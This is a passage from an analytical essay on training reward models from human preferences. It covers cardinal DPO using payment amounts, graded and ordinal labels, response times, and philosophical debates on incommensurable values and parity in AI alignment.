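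Whitfill and Slocum make the fullest case for asking about strength of preference. In their leading example, two models answer three prompts. One avoids a critical medical error that the other makes, but loses narrowly on the remaining two prompts because of spelling and style. Comparisons therefore give the safer model one win and the other model two. If avoiding the medical error is worth 100 and the other two improvements are worth 0.2 each, the safer model is far better overall, but nobody could tell that from the wins alone.

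### One set of comparisons, two best models

Their Theorem 4.1 states that no training method using only comparisons between responses can return the best available model for every preference a developer might have. The proof needs just two prompts and two models.

Suppose, using the stain and tax prompts again, that a laundry company and an accounting firm each want a chatbot. Both firms prefer C to B on the stain prompt and the correct date to a vague reply on the tax prompt. The first available model gives C and the vague reply, and the second gives B and the correct date. The laundry company prefers the first model because stains matter more to it, while the accounting firm prefers the second.

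The two firms agree about every pair of responses to the stain question and every pair of responses to the tax question, so their comparison data will be identical, no matter how much is collected. A training method that receives the same data and the same two models to choose from must return the same model to both firms, so one firm gets the model it likes less. Choosing at random doesn't help, because at least one firm will then get the model it likes less at least half the time.

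The theorem matters only if training involves trade-offs. When some available model gives the best response to every prompt, a ranking is enough to find it. To show that trade-offs occur, Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 held-out pairs during a run of direct preference optimization (DPO). The average loss fell, but it rose for 27% of the pairs, so some answers evidently got worse while others improved. This doesn't show that improving some answers required making others worse, since a model can also get worse on a prompt by generalising badly from its training data.

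The proof also assumes that annotators never make mistakes, so someone who thinks choice frequencies reveal strength of preference can accept the theorem but deny that it describes real annotators. Whitfill and Slocum reply that frequencies reflect how easy a flaw is to notice, and that most pairs receive only one judgement anyway.

The theorem does not show that anyone has to supply a number. The two firms agree even about gambles among the responses to a single prompt, so only a question that spans both prompts can distinguish them, such as whether it is better to improve the stain answer from B to C or the tax answer from vague to correct. This is still a comparison, but of two improvements instead of two responses. Kaufmann and colleagues point to a 1955 result by Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet that, like Alt's, derives an interval scale from rankings of improvements. Developers could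 therefore ask people which of two improvements is larger, or how large each one is. Whitfill and Slocum chose the second and used money as the unit.

### Paying for a better paragraph

Whitfill and Slocum showed annotators two responses to a prompt and asked them to put the better one on top. The annotators then entered the most they would be happy to pay to get it instead of the worse one. Whitfill and Slocum also tried asking for the value of improvements relative to a reference improvement set at 1. The final data set includes both kinds of answer, with over 25,000 judgements on conversations from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic data set. The annotators said that giving an amount made each judgement take 6% to 10% longer.

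The reward model then learns from the amounts by regression. If a labeler would pay w to replace response y with y′, the penalty is

(r(y′) − r(y) − w)².

If someone would pay $2 to replace A with B and $1 to replace B with C, scores of 0, 2 and 3 for A, B and C fit both answers with no penalty. If the same person would pay $4 to replace A with C, no scores fit all three answers. The best compromise puts B $2.33 above A and C $1.33 above B, which leaves each answer off by 33 cents. Unlike the Bradley-Terry penalty for a single choice, which keeps shrinking as the gap between scores grows, this penalty is lowest at a finite gap.

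Theorem 4.2 is the counterpart to the impossibility result. Given amounts for every pair of responses to every prompt, fitting a reward model to them and then training to maximise average reward always finds the developer's preferred model. For the experiments, Whitfill and Slocum used cardinal DPO, a version that takes less compute, which skips the reward model and fits the language model's own probabilities to the amounts.

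Five people supplied the amounts, some undergraduates and some freelancers with labelling experience, and each training example came from one person. On a small separate set that several people labelled, their answers matched about 67% of the time. Whitfill and Slocum print one example with a high amount, 6.34, and one with a low amount, 0.13. In the high one, the prompt asks about data structures and the rejected response is only "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error message. In the low one, both responses explain "nuclear family" accurately and the preferred one is more formal. These amounts are sensible, but a coarse scale would also distinguish a full answer from an error message.

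They also found that the distribution of amounts was more peaked than the logistic curve, with thinner tails, and took this as evidence against the Bradley-Terry model. But that model describes how judgements of a single pair vary. The amounts come from thousands of different pairs, so their distribution depends on which pairs are in the data set as well as on the noise.

As their main check, Whitfill and Slocum trained one model on the amounts and another on the comparisons alone, then used each to predict amounts that neither had seen. The first model's squared error was 56% lower. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the first model had trained on the same kind of data and the second had never seen an amount. Squared error also penalises a model for using the wrong unit. If the true amounts are 1, 2 and 3 and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the predictions are exactly proportional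 but the average squared error is 4.7. Whitfill and Slocum rescaled the amounts to match the spread of Bradley-Terry gaps before training, which should reduce this problem. Even if the amounts were random, a model trained on them would learn their typical size and could have a lower error for that reason. Kaufmann and colleagues' measure, the correlation between true and predicted gap sizes, would have been a fairer test because it ignores the unit.

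### Three experiments

The first experiment tests the theory most directly. Whitfill and Slocum took pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that a labeler could see every difference and say which model was better overall. For each prompt, the labelers also said which response they preferred and by how much. Training could only produce a mixture of the two models, and a method counted as correct if it put more weight on a model the labeler liked at least as much as the other.

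When each model gives one fixed answer per prompt, ordinary DPO gives more weight to the model that wins on more prompts. Cardinal DPO adds up the dollar amounts of each model's wins and gives more weight to the model with the larger total. If one model has a single win worth $5 and the other has two wins worth $1 and $1.50, ordinary DPO favors the second model and cardinal DPO favors the first.

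Over 401 cases, cardinal DPO chose correctly 90.3% of the time and DPO 83.3%. They disagreed in 48 cases, where cardinal DPO was right 91.7% of the time and DPO 33.3%. These last two percentages add up to more than 100 because both choices counted as correct when the labeler was indifferent. That implies 12 cases in which both were right, 32 in which only cardinal DPO was right and 4 in which only DPO was. So the labelers' totals predicted their overall preferences better than a count of wins did, as the theory requires.

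The size of the effect calls for caution. Whitfill and Slocum say they piloted several ways of assigning the labelling and expanded the one that showed promising results, and their standard errors, between 1 and 2 percentage points for the full sample, don't account for that selection. Two models that differ on three prompts are also much easier to compare than two real models, and even here counting wins gave the same answer as adding amounts in 88% of cases.

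The second experiment required a known true value for every response, so an existing reward model's scores served as the true values. For each pair of responses from a large public data set, cardinal DPO received the difference between the two scores, and DPO received only its sign. Each method then trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Cardinal DPO reached a 50% higher average score, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after 14,000. Its advantage came from pairs with medium and large differences, while the methods performed about equally on pairs with small ones.

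This experiment shows that training can use information about gaps if somebody provides it. It can't show that people can provide that information, because the labels were exact and came from the same model that later judged the results. The "true" scale also depended on the proposal, since Whitfill and Slocum obtained it by taking Skywork, a reward model already trained on comparisons, and training it further on their own payment data.

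The third experiment used the human amounts and the same training procedure. On held-out pairs, the model trained with cardinal DPO assigned a higher probability to the preferred response 51.6% of the time, compared with 51.1% for DPO. Whitfill and Slocum expected similar results because the amounts should help a model get the important prompts right, not more prompts overall. When they weighted each pair by its amount, cardinal DPO scored 56.7% and DPO 52.8%. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged importance instead, the scores were 49.0% and 46.0%. Cardinal DPO also did better on pairs where the improvement was in substance (47.2% to 44.8%), but worse where it was in style (55.6% to 66.7%).

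The direction of these results fits the theory, but the levels are close to chance. They also depend heavily on β, which in DPO corresponds to λ, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

| β | DPO | Cardinal DPO | DPO, weighted by amount | Cardinal DPO, weighted by amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.0% | 65.0% | 47.2% | 75.6% |
| 0.1 | 51.1% | 51.6% | 52.8% | 56.7% |
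| 0.25 | 34.0% | 34.0% | 22.8% | 28.2% |

Whitfill and Slocum describe the advantage as robust across β, and cardinal DPO indeed never does worse. But at β = 0.25 both methods ranked two thirds of the pairs incorrectly, and they did even worse on the pairs that mattered most. Something other than missing information about strength of preference was going wrong in these runs.

On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts on which a model competes against GPT-4, the model trained on amounts won 5.9% of the time and the one trained on comparisons won 3.8%. Whitfill and Slocum report this as 55% more wins, but the difference is about ten wins, and they give no margin of error. The two methods performed almost the same on three tests of knowledge and reasoning.

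### What a dollar has to mean

Whitfill and Slocum chose money because $5 is worth five times as much as $1, which is true only if each extra dollar matters as much as the last. They assume this throughout, and for small sums the assumption makes little difference. Suppose that the value of money to a person grows with its logarithm, as economists often assume, and that the person has $10,000. An improvement they would pay $50 for is then worth 5.01 times as much to them as one they would pay $10 for. If they have only $100, it is worth 6.6 times as much. The distortion is largest for the most serious errors, where a person's budget limits how much they would pay.

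Assuming linearity in money also excludes people whose payments don't match the scale that predicts their choices among gambles. Theorem 4.2 equates an amount of money with a difference in r, and Theorem A.1 defines r as that scale. The person discussed earlier has strengths of preference (0, 1, 3) but dislikes risk, so (0, 2, 3) fits their choices among gambles. Asked for amounts with no gamble involved, they might pay $1 to replace A with B and $2 to replace B with C. Training on those amounts would favour the erratic model, although this person prefers the steady one.

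The labelers never paid the amounts they named. Whitfill and Slocum claim that hypothetical and real payments usually don't differ much, citing a 2005 meta-analysis. Overstatement would be harmful if it were greater for some kinds of improvement than for others, for instance if labelers named large sums for safety because that seems responsible. Overstating every amount by the same factor would only change the unit. The labelers also weren't the users. An undergraduate who checks an answer about drug doses isn't going to take the drug, and the theorem is about the developer's preferences, not the labelers'.

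A single amount also leaves out how often a prompt comes up, which the r of Theorem A.1 includes. Someone asked what one better answer is worth has no reason to multiply that value by the number of people who will ask the question. A developer can correct for this by sampling prompts in proportion to their use.

Finally, Theorem A.2 doesn't justify dividing each labeler's amounts by that labeler's standard deviation. Suppose one labeler receives mostly small talk and names sums from 10 cents to $1, while another receives mostly medical questions and names sums from $5 to $50. After the division, a typical improvement to small talk counts as much as a typical improvement to medical advice, which removes the information the amounts were meant to supply. If the prompts were assigned at random, each of the five labelers saw a similar mix, and the division does little harm.

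### Grades of "better"

Many annotators already fill in graded forms, which offer an easier way to measure strength, but words such as "slightly better" must then be turned into numbers. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists three methods that developers have used. The first demands a margin, so the reward gap for a "significantly better" response must exceed the usual gap by about 3 before the penalty becomes small. The second multiplies the penalty by a weight. The third replaces the recorded choice with a probability, which implies a particular gap under the Bradley-Terry formula.

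| Grade | Margin | Weight | Probability | Gap implied by the probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 3 | 3 | 0.95 | 2.9 |
| Better | 2 | 2 | 0.85 | 1.7 |
| Slightly better | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.1 |
| Negligibly better | 0 | – | 0.65 | 0.6 |

The developers chose these numbers by hand. With the weights, one vote of "significantly better" for A outweighs two votes of "slightly better" for B, and the fitted gap favours A by log(3/2), or 0.41. Without the weights, the same three votes favour B by 0.69. Afsharrad and colleagues object that none of the three methods is based on a model of how people assign grades.

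In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) had annotators rate each of two responses on a five-point scale for helpfulness and other qualities, then compare them using six grades from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", with no option for a tie. The grades had a correlation of 0.90 with the differences between the helpfulness ratings, though the same annotators had given both within minutes. Comparisons also picked up differences that ratings missed, as 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings still had a consistent preference.

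Annotators agreed only moderately on the grades, at 0.489 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Wang and colleagues raised agreement to 0.878 by averaging the three most similar grades for each pair, rounding the result, and dropping pairs where the grades were far apart or the average rounded to zero. Averaging requires the steps between grades to be equal. If two annotators choose "slightly better" (1) and one chooses "much better" (3), the average of 1.67 rounds to "better" (2), which nobody chose.

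They then compared reward models on RewardBench, which checks whether a model scores the better of two responses higher. A regression on helpfulness ratings reached 93.0%, a Bradley-Terry model with weights 92.7%, and the plain and margin versions 91.5% each. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the data matters little as long as the model uses all the information in it, including the strength of preference. But RewardBench only tests order, so a reward model could get the size of every gap wrong and still score 100%. When they trained language models with the plain, margin and weighted versions of DPO, the Arena-Hard scores were 52.8%, 52.6% and 52.9%, each plus or minus about 3 points. The model they started from had scored 55.7%.

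A grade such as "slightly better" can also mean two different things. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, propose telling annotators that it means 75% of people would prefer the response, and assume that annotators' guesses about this share are right on average. Under that instruction, a grade estimates how many people would prefer the response, not how much better it is. Someone judging two answers that differ by one obvious spelling mistake should then choose the strongest grade, because nearly everyone would prefer the correct one, but under the ordinary meaning they would choose "slightly better", because the mistake is minor. A data set that mixes the two meanings has no single scale.

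### Why averaging ratings assumes equal steps

Ratings from 1 to 5 are only ordered labels. Whitfill and Slocum reject them because a 5 isn't five times as good as a 1. Equal steps between ratings would be enough to justify averaging them, but that weaker claim also needs support.

The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang examined this problem in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019), which is about surveys that ask people whether they are "very happy", "pretty happy" or "not too happy". Their argument also applies to ratings of responses. Suppose that quality is normally distributed for each of two models. The steady model's responses have an average quality of 3 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the erratic model's have an average of 2.8 with a standard deviation of 1. Replacing every quality q with e^q keeps all the responses in the same order but gives the erratic model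 the higher average, 27.1 against 22.8, because the average of e^q under a normal distribution is e raised to the mean plus half the variance. When the more variable model starts with the higher average, the curve −e^(−kq) reverses the order of the averages for a large enough k. So if the ratings record only order, such a curve can reverse the comparison of averages unless the two standard deviations are exactly equal. Bond and Lang applied this argument to nine areas of happiness research and reversed the standard result in each.

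Caspar Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik replied in 2020 that such reversals require people to use the scale very unevenly, and that the evidence suggests they use it more or less evenly. In the example, e^q makes the step from 4 to 5 count about 20 times as much as the step from 1 to 2. Even the mildest exponential curve that reverses the ranking of the two models makes the top step about five times the bottom one, and a developer can ask whether that is believable. For chatbot answers, steps are most likely to be unequal at the bottom. An empty reply and instructions that could poison someone both get a 1, because 1 is the lowest grade. Graded comparisons have a similar limit at their top grade, but amounts of money do not.

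### Learning the steps from data

Afsharrad and colleagues estimate the width of each grade from the data. Their model places thresholds along the scale of reward gaps, and an annotator's grade depends on which thresholds the gap exceeds after logistic noise is added. Suppose two responses are equally good, and annotators rate the second one at least "slightly better" 27% of the time and at least "better" 5% of the time. The thresholds are then at log(0.73/0.27) = 1.0 and log(0.95/0.05) = 2.9, so "slightly better" covers noisy gaps from 1.0 to 2.9.

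The unit still comes from the logistic curve, so this method combines asking for strength with inferring it from how often people give each answer. It also has a familiar problem, described in the paper's Theorem 3.1. If a reward model can put every training pair between the right thresholds, multiplying all rewards and thresholds by the same factor lowers the training loss further, so no finite solution is best. Afsharrad and colleagues penalize large thresholds to keep the rewards and thresholds finite.

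They trained three base models on each of two data sets and compared their method with the three hand-set ones. The main version, which uses the same thresholds in both directions, had the best overall score in 7 of 12 comparisons on two benchmarks. When they shifted the training labels by one grade, the RewardBench results barely changed, presumably because the thresholds moved with the labels. On a held-out test set, the model predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time. Reward models trained by the hand-set methods, with thresholds fitted afterwards, came within one grade at most 48.7% of the time, so the learned gaps carried information about strength.

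Afsharrad and colleagues' model made 35% fewer ranking errors than a plain Bradley-Terry model, and the average reward gap on misranked pairs fell from 3.8 to 0.5. They take this to mean that the remaining errors are mild. But their penalty on large thresholds also shrinks all the gaps, so some of the fall may be a change of scale.

Other methods learn from the order of grades but assume the grades are equally spaced when they compute the reward. The reward model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives each response a probability distribution over grades from 1 to 9. Training raises the probability that the chosen response gets a higher grade than the rejected one, which depends only on the order of the grades. The final reward, however, is the average grade. Suppose one response always gets a 5, and another gets a 2 half the time and a 7 half the time. Each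 gets the higher grade half the time, but their averages are 5 and 4.5. If the higher grades were worth enough more than their labels suggest, the second response would have the higher reward. Using the most probable grade instead of the average would avoid the assumption of equal spacing, but it lowered accuracy by 9 to 17 points, mostly because of ties.

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) do the same in *WildReward*, with grades that users were not asked to give. They used a language model to sort users' follow-up messages in real conversations by level of satisfaction, from outright rejection to explicit approval, and kept 186,000 examples in four grades. They chose a training method that does not assume "uniform intervals" between the grades. But their reward is the expected grade, with the grades numbered 1 to 4, so a step from rejection to correction counts as much as one from engagement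 to approval.

### Response times

A quick choice by an annotator also suggests a strong preference. In one standard model of decisions, evidence for each option builds up until it reaches a threshold, and it builds up faster when the options are further apart in value. Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Nick Netzer showed in *Time Will Tell* (2021) that response times can reveal which option a person prefers without any assumption about the distribution of noise in their choices. Their main result does not cover how strongly the person prefers it.

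Decision times also depend on how fast the annotator reads and how long the responses are. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore compare times only within groups, for instance among the judgements of a single annotator, and use only their order. If someone chose in 1.2 seconds on one pair and 2.3 seconds on another, the method favours a larger reward gap for the first pair but does not specify how much larger. This gives a ranking of improvements across prompts, which Theorem 4.1 shows is missing from ordinary comparisons.

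In simulations where stronger preferences produced faster choices, the method matched a Bradley-Terry model using 61% to 83% as much data. A rival method that converted times directly into gaps did worse than Bradley-Terry when the simulated annotators worked at different speeds. Response times performed poorly on MultiPref, the data set of real judgements. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest this is because annotators spent much of their time on additional questions about categories and reasons. More generally, response time measures how easy a choice is, so a choice decided by a spelling mistake that everyone spots at once would count as a strong preference, as it does when developers use choice frequencies.

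MultiPref's annotators had also said whether each preference was "clear" or "slight", so Kaufmann and colleagues could test whether using these stated strengths helps. It raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 0.6 percentage points over Bradley-Terry, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.41), while using agreement among annotators had raised it by 3.0. They attribute the small gain to noise in self-reports and to the small number of usable rankings, since the method needs both labels from the same annotator. The benchmark also measures only whether the reward model orders responses correctly, so it would miss any improvement in the gaps between scores that left the order unchanged.

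## The view that some values share no common scale

The fifth view is that some pairs of responses share no common scale on which to measure how much better one is than the other. Amounts of money and labels such as "slightly better" are attempts to measure that difference. If the answers are noisy, a developer can ask more people or ask a better question, but on this view no question will produce a measurement for these pairs.

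Suppose a user wants a eulogy for her father. One draft is funny and full of family stories, and the other is solemn and beautifully phrased. An annotator reads both carefully and judges that neither is better. She has all the information she needs, and she doesn't find the drafts equally good, as two copies of the same draft would be. A reward model still has to assign each draft a number.

### Three claims about comparing values

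Philosophers call values incommensurable when they have no common measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) traces the idea to Greek geometry. The Greeks knew that the diagonal of a square is longer than its side, but without irrational numbers they couldn't express exactly how much longer. Some philosophers also use the word for things that nobody can rank at all, which is a different claim.

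The mildest claim is that people can rank some options that have no common unit. Ruth Chang, a philosopher at Oxford, gives an example in *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion*. Achieving a lifetime goal does much more for a person's life than enjoying a gourmet meal, but she finds it hard to believe that it is 6.4 times better on some unit of well-being. If she is right, a reward model can still rank responses correctly, and best-of-n still works. But averages also depend on how far apart the responses are. The steady model has a better average than the erratic one only if the step from A to B is larger than the step from B to C. If the most anyone can truly say is that the two steps are roughly similar, there may be no fact about which model is better.

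A stronger claim is that some options can't be ranked at all. Joseph Raz described a person choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, and they don't seem equally good. Raz concluded that the careers are incomparable.

Chang accepts Raz's description but not his conclusion. In her view such options are "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. She considers a line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, that runs from Michelangelo down to someone clearly less creative than Mozart. That last sculptor is comparable with Mozart, because he is worse. Chang thinks a small difference of one kind can't make two comparable things incomparable, so everyone up the line is comparable with Mozart, including Michelangelo. The reasoning resembles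 the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, a worry Luke Elson raised in 2014.

### The small-improvement argument

Raz and Chang both rely on an argument about small improvements. Luce, whose choice axiom underlies the Bradley-Terry model, published a version of it in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa.

Call the funny eulogy F and the solemn one S, and let S+ be the solemn one with a clumsy phrase fixed. The annotator makes three judgements:

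- neither F nor S is better than the other;
- S+ is better than S;
- S+ is not better than F, because one repaired phrase doesn't settle the choice between a funny eulogy and a solemn one.

No reward r can represent all three judgements. The first requires r(F) = r(S), because otherwise one draft would score higher and count as better. The second requires r(S+) > r(S), so r(S+) > r(F), which contradicts the third. The annotator's preferences are incomplete in the sense used in the expected utility theorem. The contradiction doesn't depend on the size of any gap in reward, so monotone transformations can't remove it. Even an ordinal scale is therefore too strong for these drafts, and the view that only the ranking matters fails along with the others.

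Asking annotators how much they would pay doesn't help. Suppose an annotator would pay $1 to replace S with S+ and nothing to exchange F for either of them. The regression that Whitfill and Slocum use would then score S, F and S+ at $0, $0.33 and $0.67, so the difference between every pair would be off by 33 cents. Chang also objects more generally to money as a measure, because the amount someone would accept to give up a good doesn't show whether any sum represents the good's value.

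Gambles do not solve this problem either. If the annotator is asked what chance of a perfect eulogy, with a useless one otherwise, would be as good as F, she might prefer F when the chance is 60% and the gamble when it is 80%, but be unable to say which is better in between. The theorem requires a single probability, and she can give only a range.

Choice frequencies would give a misleading answer. For example, annotators who must choose might pick S+ over S 99% of the time but split almost evenly between F and either of them.

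| Comparison | Annotators' choices | Best Bradley-Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| S+ chosen over S | 99% | 82% |
| S+ chosen over F | 53% | 70% |
| F chosen over S | 50% | 67% |

The fitted model places F between S and S+, although the annotators hardly distinguish it from either. But these choices don't prove that the answers share no common scale. Thurstone's equation produces the same figures if F and S have equal value and S+ is slightly better, just as it did for two answers that differ only by a typo. Since a single scale with the right kind of noise can produce the same choices, the small-improvement argument has to rest on what people judge after reflection.

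Kangyu Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, describes a related limit of choice data. Someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may prefer Lisbon, may have picked arbitrarily, or may have started without a preference and formed one by thinking it over, and the recorded choice is the same in all three cases. A developer could add an "incommensurable" button next to the tie button, but Wang doubts that ordinary annotators could reliably tell incommensurable options from equal ones or from ones they feel unsure about.

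### Chang's argument about AI

Scoring options with real numbers assumes that, of any two options, either one is better or they are equally good, because any two real numbers are either equal or one is greater. In *Three Dogmas of Normativity*, Chang calls this assumption trichotomy and suggests that people carried it over from lengths and weights, where it works. Putting a bungee jump and a hot bath on one scale of pleasure would require an exchange rate between the two kinds of pleasure, perhaps 1.246 to 1, and another between quality and quantity. She considers exact rates like these implausible for almost any complex value.

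Chang uses a thought experiment to answer the objection that better, worse and equal exhaust the possibilities by definition. She imagines people who recognise only "better" and "worse" and call everything else incomparable. They would be baffled to hear that two talks were equally interesting. We would say that they had overlooked a relation, not that they used the word "comparable" differently from us. She argues that we may have overlooked parity in the same way.

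She has applied this to AI since at least 2021, when she wrote in the New Statesman that "There is no meterstick of human values." According to the *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, she is also dissatisfied with splitting a goal into several criteria and adjusting their weights until the results look acceptable. This method still assumes that one option must be better than the other or that the two must be equal.

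Chang's remedy is to let the system report a fourth result and leave the decision to a person, according to The Dartmouth's *Oxford professor Ruth Chang discusses AI and human values* (2024). In *Human in the Loop!* she argues that the system shouldn't just flip a coin. She accepts a coin flip when the chooser is uncertain, when the options can't be compared, or when a vague concept leaves the answer open. When options are on a par, though, nothing about how they compare makes a coin flip acceptable. A person can instead commit to one of them, and on Chang's account the commitment creates a new reason to choose it. The daughter who decides that her father's funeral should make people laugh gains a new reason to use the funny draft.

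In *Ruth Chang*, a February 2026 interview in the student newspaper Cherwell, the reporter objected that such a system would decide badly only in hard cases and would do fine in the easy ones, which are the majority. Chang compared a system that always decides to well-meaning parents who choose their child's career, city and spouse. Each choice might be reasonable, but the child would end up living the parents' version of his life. She also said machines cannot make commitments for us. Her argument is about who should choose, and it would apply even if the system's scores were accurate.

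*The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a project Chang leads on this idea. In its recruitment example, the software would flag a hard choice between candidates, and the hiring committee would say which values matter most. The committee's answer would also change how the algorithm works later. The project was an early test, with one year of funding and simplified "toy" models.

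Stephen Downes, who writes about learning and technology, objected to the New Statesman article that deep learning systems weigh many complex possibilities, as people do. That is true, but a reward model weighs them to produce one number, and Chang objects to that number. Kangyu Wang agrees with much of her diagnosis but complains that she doesn't say which kind of AI she means. He also points out that people have long let ordinary software make decisions without requiring it to recognise hard choices.

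### Preferences as a starting point

Chang questions the structure of comparisons, while Zhi-Xuan, Carroll, Franklin and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that researchers shouldn't treat preferences as basic, either as what values are or as what an AI system should satisfy. They divide the approach they oppose into four theses: that rational choice theory describes how people behave, that expected utility maximisation is the standard for rational agents, that aligning an AI with one person means matching that person's preferences, and that aligning it with many people means aggregating theirs.

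Reward modelling depends on the first thesis when it treats annotators as noisy maximisers of a utility function. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that this leaves out incomplete preferences and incommensurable values. They argue that preferences result from how a person weighs values, and that sometimes the person has not worked out, or cannot work out, how to trade one value against another. In such a case, the eulogy annotator's click records an answer she gave because the form required one.

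Their objection to expected utility as a norm matters because Savage defended the axioms as rules for how a careful person should choose. Completeness is a poor rule of this kind, because the annotator may become more certain that neither draft is better when she takes more care, and it's hard to say what mistake she has made. The economist Robert Aumann had already developed a utility theory without completeness in 1962.

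Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems follow normative standards instead of preferences. These standards would suit each system's social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and everyone with a stake in the system would negotiate them. For the eulogy, such a standard might require the assistant to get the facts of the father's life right and leave the tone to the daughter. Wang replies that the standards can also produce hard choices. For example, an assistant that should be both honest and kind still has to decide how to respond to a bad poem.

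The habit that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise is common. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that most leave "values" undefined and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in.

### Ignorance and vagueness

The simplest reply to the small-improvement argument is that one eulogy is better and the annotator can't tell which. If so, a scale exists and better evidence could reveal it. Wang calls this a minority position among philosophers and answers it with the example of Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. Wang thinks the choice would have remained hard even if the student had known exactly how much he would contribute and how much she would suffer. The example is persuasive, but it relies on an intuition about choosing with more knowledge than anyone has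 had.

John Broome replies that apparent incomparability is vagueness. If we keep F fixed and line up versions of the solemn draft from dreadful to magnificent, the worst are clearly worse than F, the best are clearly better, and in between there is a zone where neither draft seems better. According to Broome, the claim that a solemn version in this zone is better than F is neither true nor false, like the claim that a man with thinning hair is bald.

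Broome's argument uses what he calls the collapsing principle. If it is false that F is better than some solemn version, and not false that the version is better than F, then the version is better than F. Suppose the zone contained versions for which both comparisons are false. Near its upper edge there should be borderline versions for which it is unclear whether they are better than F, though F is certainly not better than them. The principle implies that each of these is better than F, so there can be no borderline cases at the edge. Since words like "better" do have borderline cases, Broome concludes that the whole zone is vague.

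According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, many counterexamples to the principle make the argument less convincing. Other philosophers defend vagueness as the simpler explanation, because we already know that evaluative words are vague and may not need a new relation to explain hard cases. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2019) treats disputes about the safety of AI systems as a problem of vagueness, and also draws on Chang's theory to describe the dilemmas that developers face in design, training and deployment.

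If Broome is right, there are many ways of making "better eulogy" precise, some of which rank F above S+ and others S+ above F, and none of them is the correct one. A reward model that uses one of them still uses a scale that nothing in the annotators' judgements supports. So vagueness removes the need for Chang's fourth relation, but only the reply from ignorance gives developers a true number to learn.

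### Does comparing require a common unit?

Some philosophers think that anyone who compares two options must already be using a common measure. Donald Regan defends a strong version, on which a single value settles every conflict. One argument for a common measure starts from Chang's example. If we can say that a lifetime achievement beats a gourmet meal by a lot and beats a good film by slightly less, we are ranking differences in value. By the results of Alt, Suppes and Winet, a full ranking of differences determines an interval scale.

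Chang calls it an assumption that values must share a common unit if they can be compared. Her position is consistent if people can't rank some differences between options, because the results that derive a common unit from comparisons require people to rank every pair of differences, however unlike the options are. The Greek example can support her opponents, though, because the side and diagonal of a square turned out to share a scale once mathematicians accepted irrational numbers. But a similar extension wouldn't help with parity, where two options are comparable but neither is better and they aren't equal, because any two real numbers are either equal or one is greater.

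An intermediate position is that each conflict has some value that settles it, but that this value differs between conflicts. Comfort to the family might settle the choice of eulogy, and accuracy might settle the choice between two answers about tax. Rewards would then make sense within each prompt. But training adds rewards across prompts, and there would be no common value for determining how much comfort is worth a given amount of accuracy.

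### The trade-offs that choices reveal

A more practical reply is that any system that acts is already trading these values against each other, whether or not anyone admits it. A reader of the blog post *Apples, Oranges, and AGI* objects that every action has some probability of exchanging one supposedly incommensurable value for another. Best-of-n supports this objection because its policy is also optimal for some set of rewards, even if the developer refuses to write them down.

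Automated driving shows how a scale can be hidden in this way. Wang describes planning software that scores each possible path by a weighted sum of safety, comfort, progress and other goals. Engineers set the weights by running test scenarios. The car then distributes risk according to these weights, though nobody claims that they reflect a defensible view of how to distribute it.

A forced choice doesn't have to express a judgement of value. Suppose the daughter must send one of the drafts to the printer tonight and picks F. If this showed that she considered F at least as good as S, then picking S on another day would show the reverse, and together the two picks would make the drafts equal in her view. She should then choose S+ over F without hesitation. If she still hesitates, no scale fits her picks, so they cannot have revealed one. The rewards we calculate from a policy accurately describe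 its probabilities, but those probabilities need not measure value, just as the probabilities of a coin toss between two careers don't measure how good the careers are.

I find this answer convincing about values, but it doesn't fully address responsibility. A company that sends the funny draft to 70% of its users affects many funerals, and it can't excuse that figure by saying it expressed no judgement.

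### Rewards without a single scale

One formal alternative represents incomplete preferences with a set of utility functions. The annotator counts as preferring one response to another only if every function in the set scores the first higher. Suppose each eulogy has a score for humour and one for dignity, and any weight on humour from 0.4 to 0.6 is reasonable, with the rest on dignity. The annotator then prefers one eulogy to another only if its weighted total is higher at every weight in that range.

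| Draft | Humour, dignity | Total, humour weighted 0.4 | Total, humour weighted 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 8, 4 | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| S | 4, 8 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| S+ | 4, 8.5 | 6.7 | 5.8 |
| Much better solemn draft | 4, 11 | 8.2 | 6.8 |

S+ beats S on both weightings, but neither S nor S+ beats F on both. The set therefore reproduces all three of the annotator's judgements, which no single reward could do. The much better draft beats F on both weightings, so the set still ranks a draft above F when the improvement is large enough.

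Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz (2022) compare such a set to a jury whose members each hold a permissible ranking. Wang turns the idea into a design in which several reward models with slightly different weights must agree before the system ranks one option above another. He treats disagreement as the sign of a hard choice, and leaves it to engineers to find out whether this works. However, reward models also disagree when they have too little data, so a developer would need a way to tell whether a disagreement comes from missing data or from incommensurable values.

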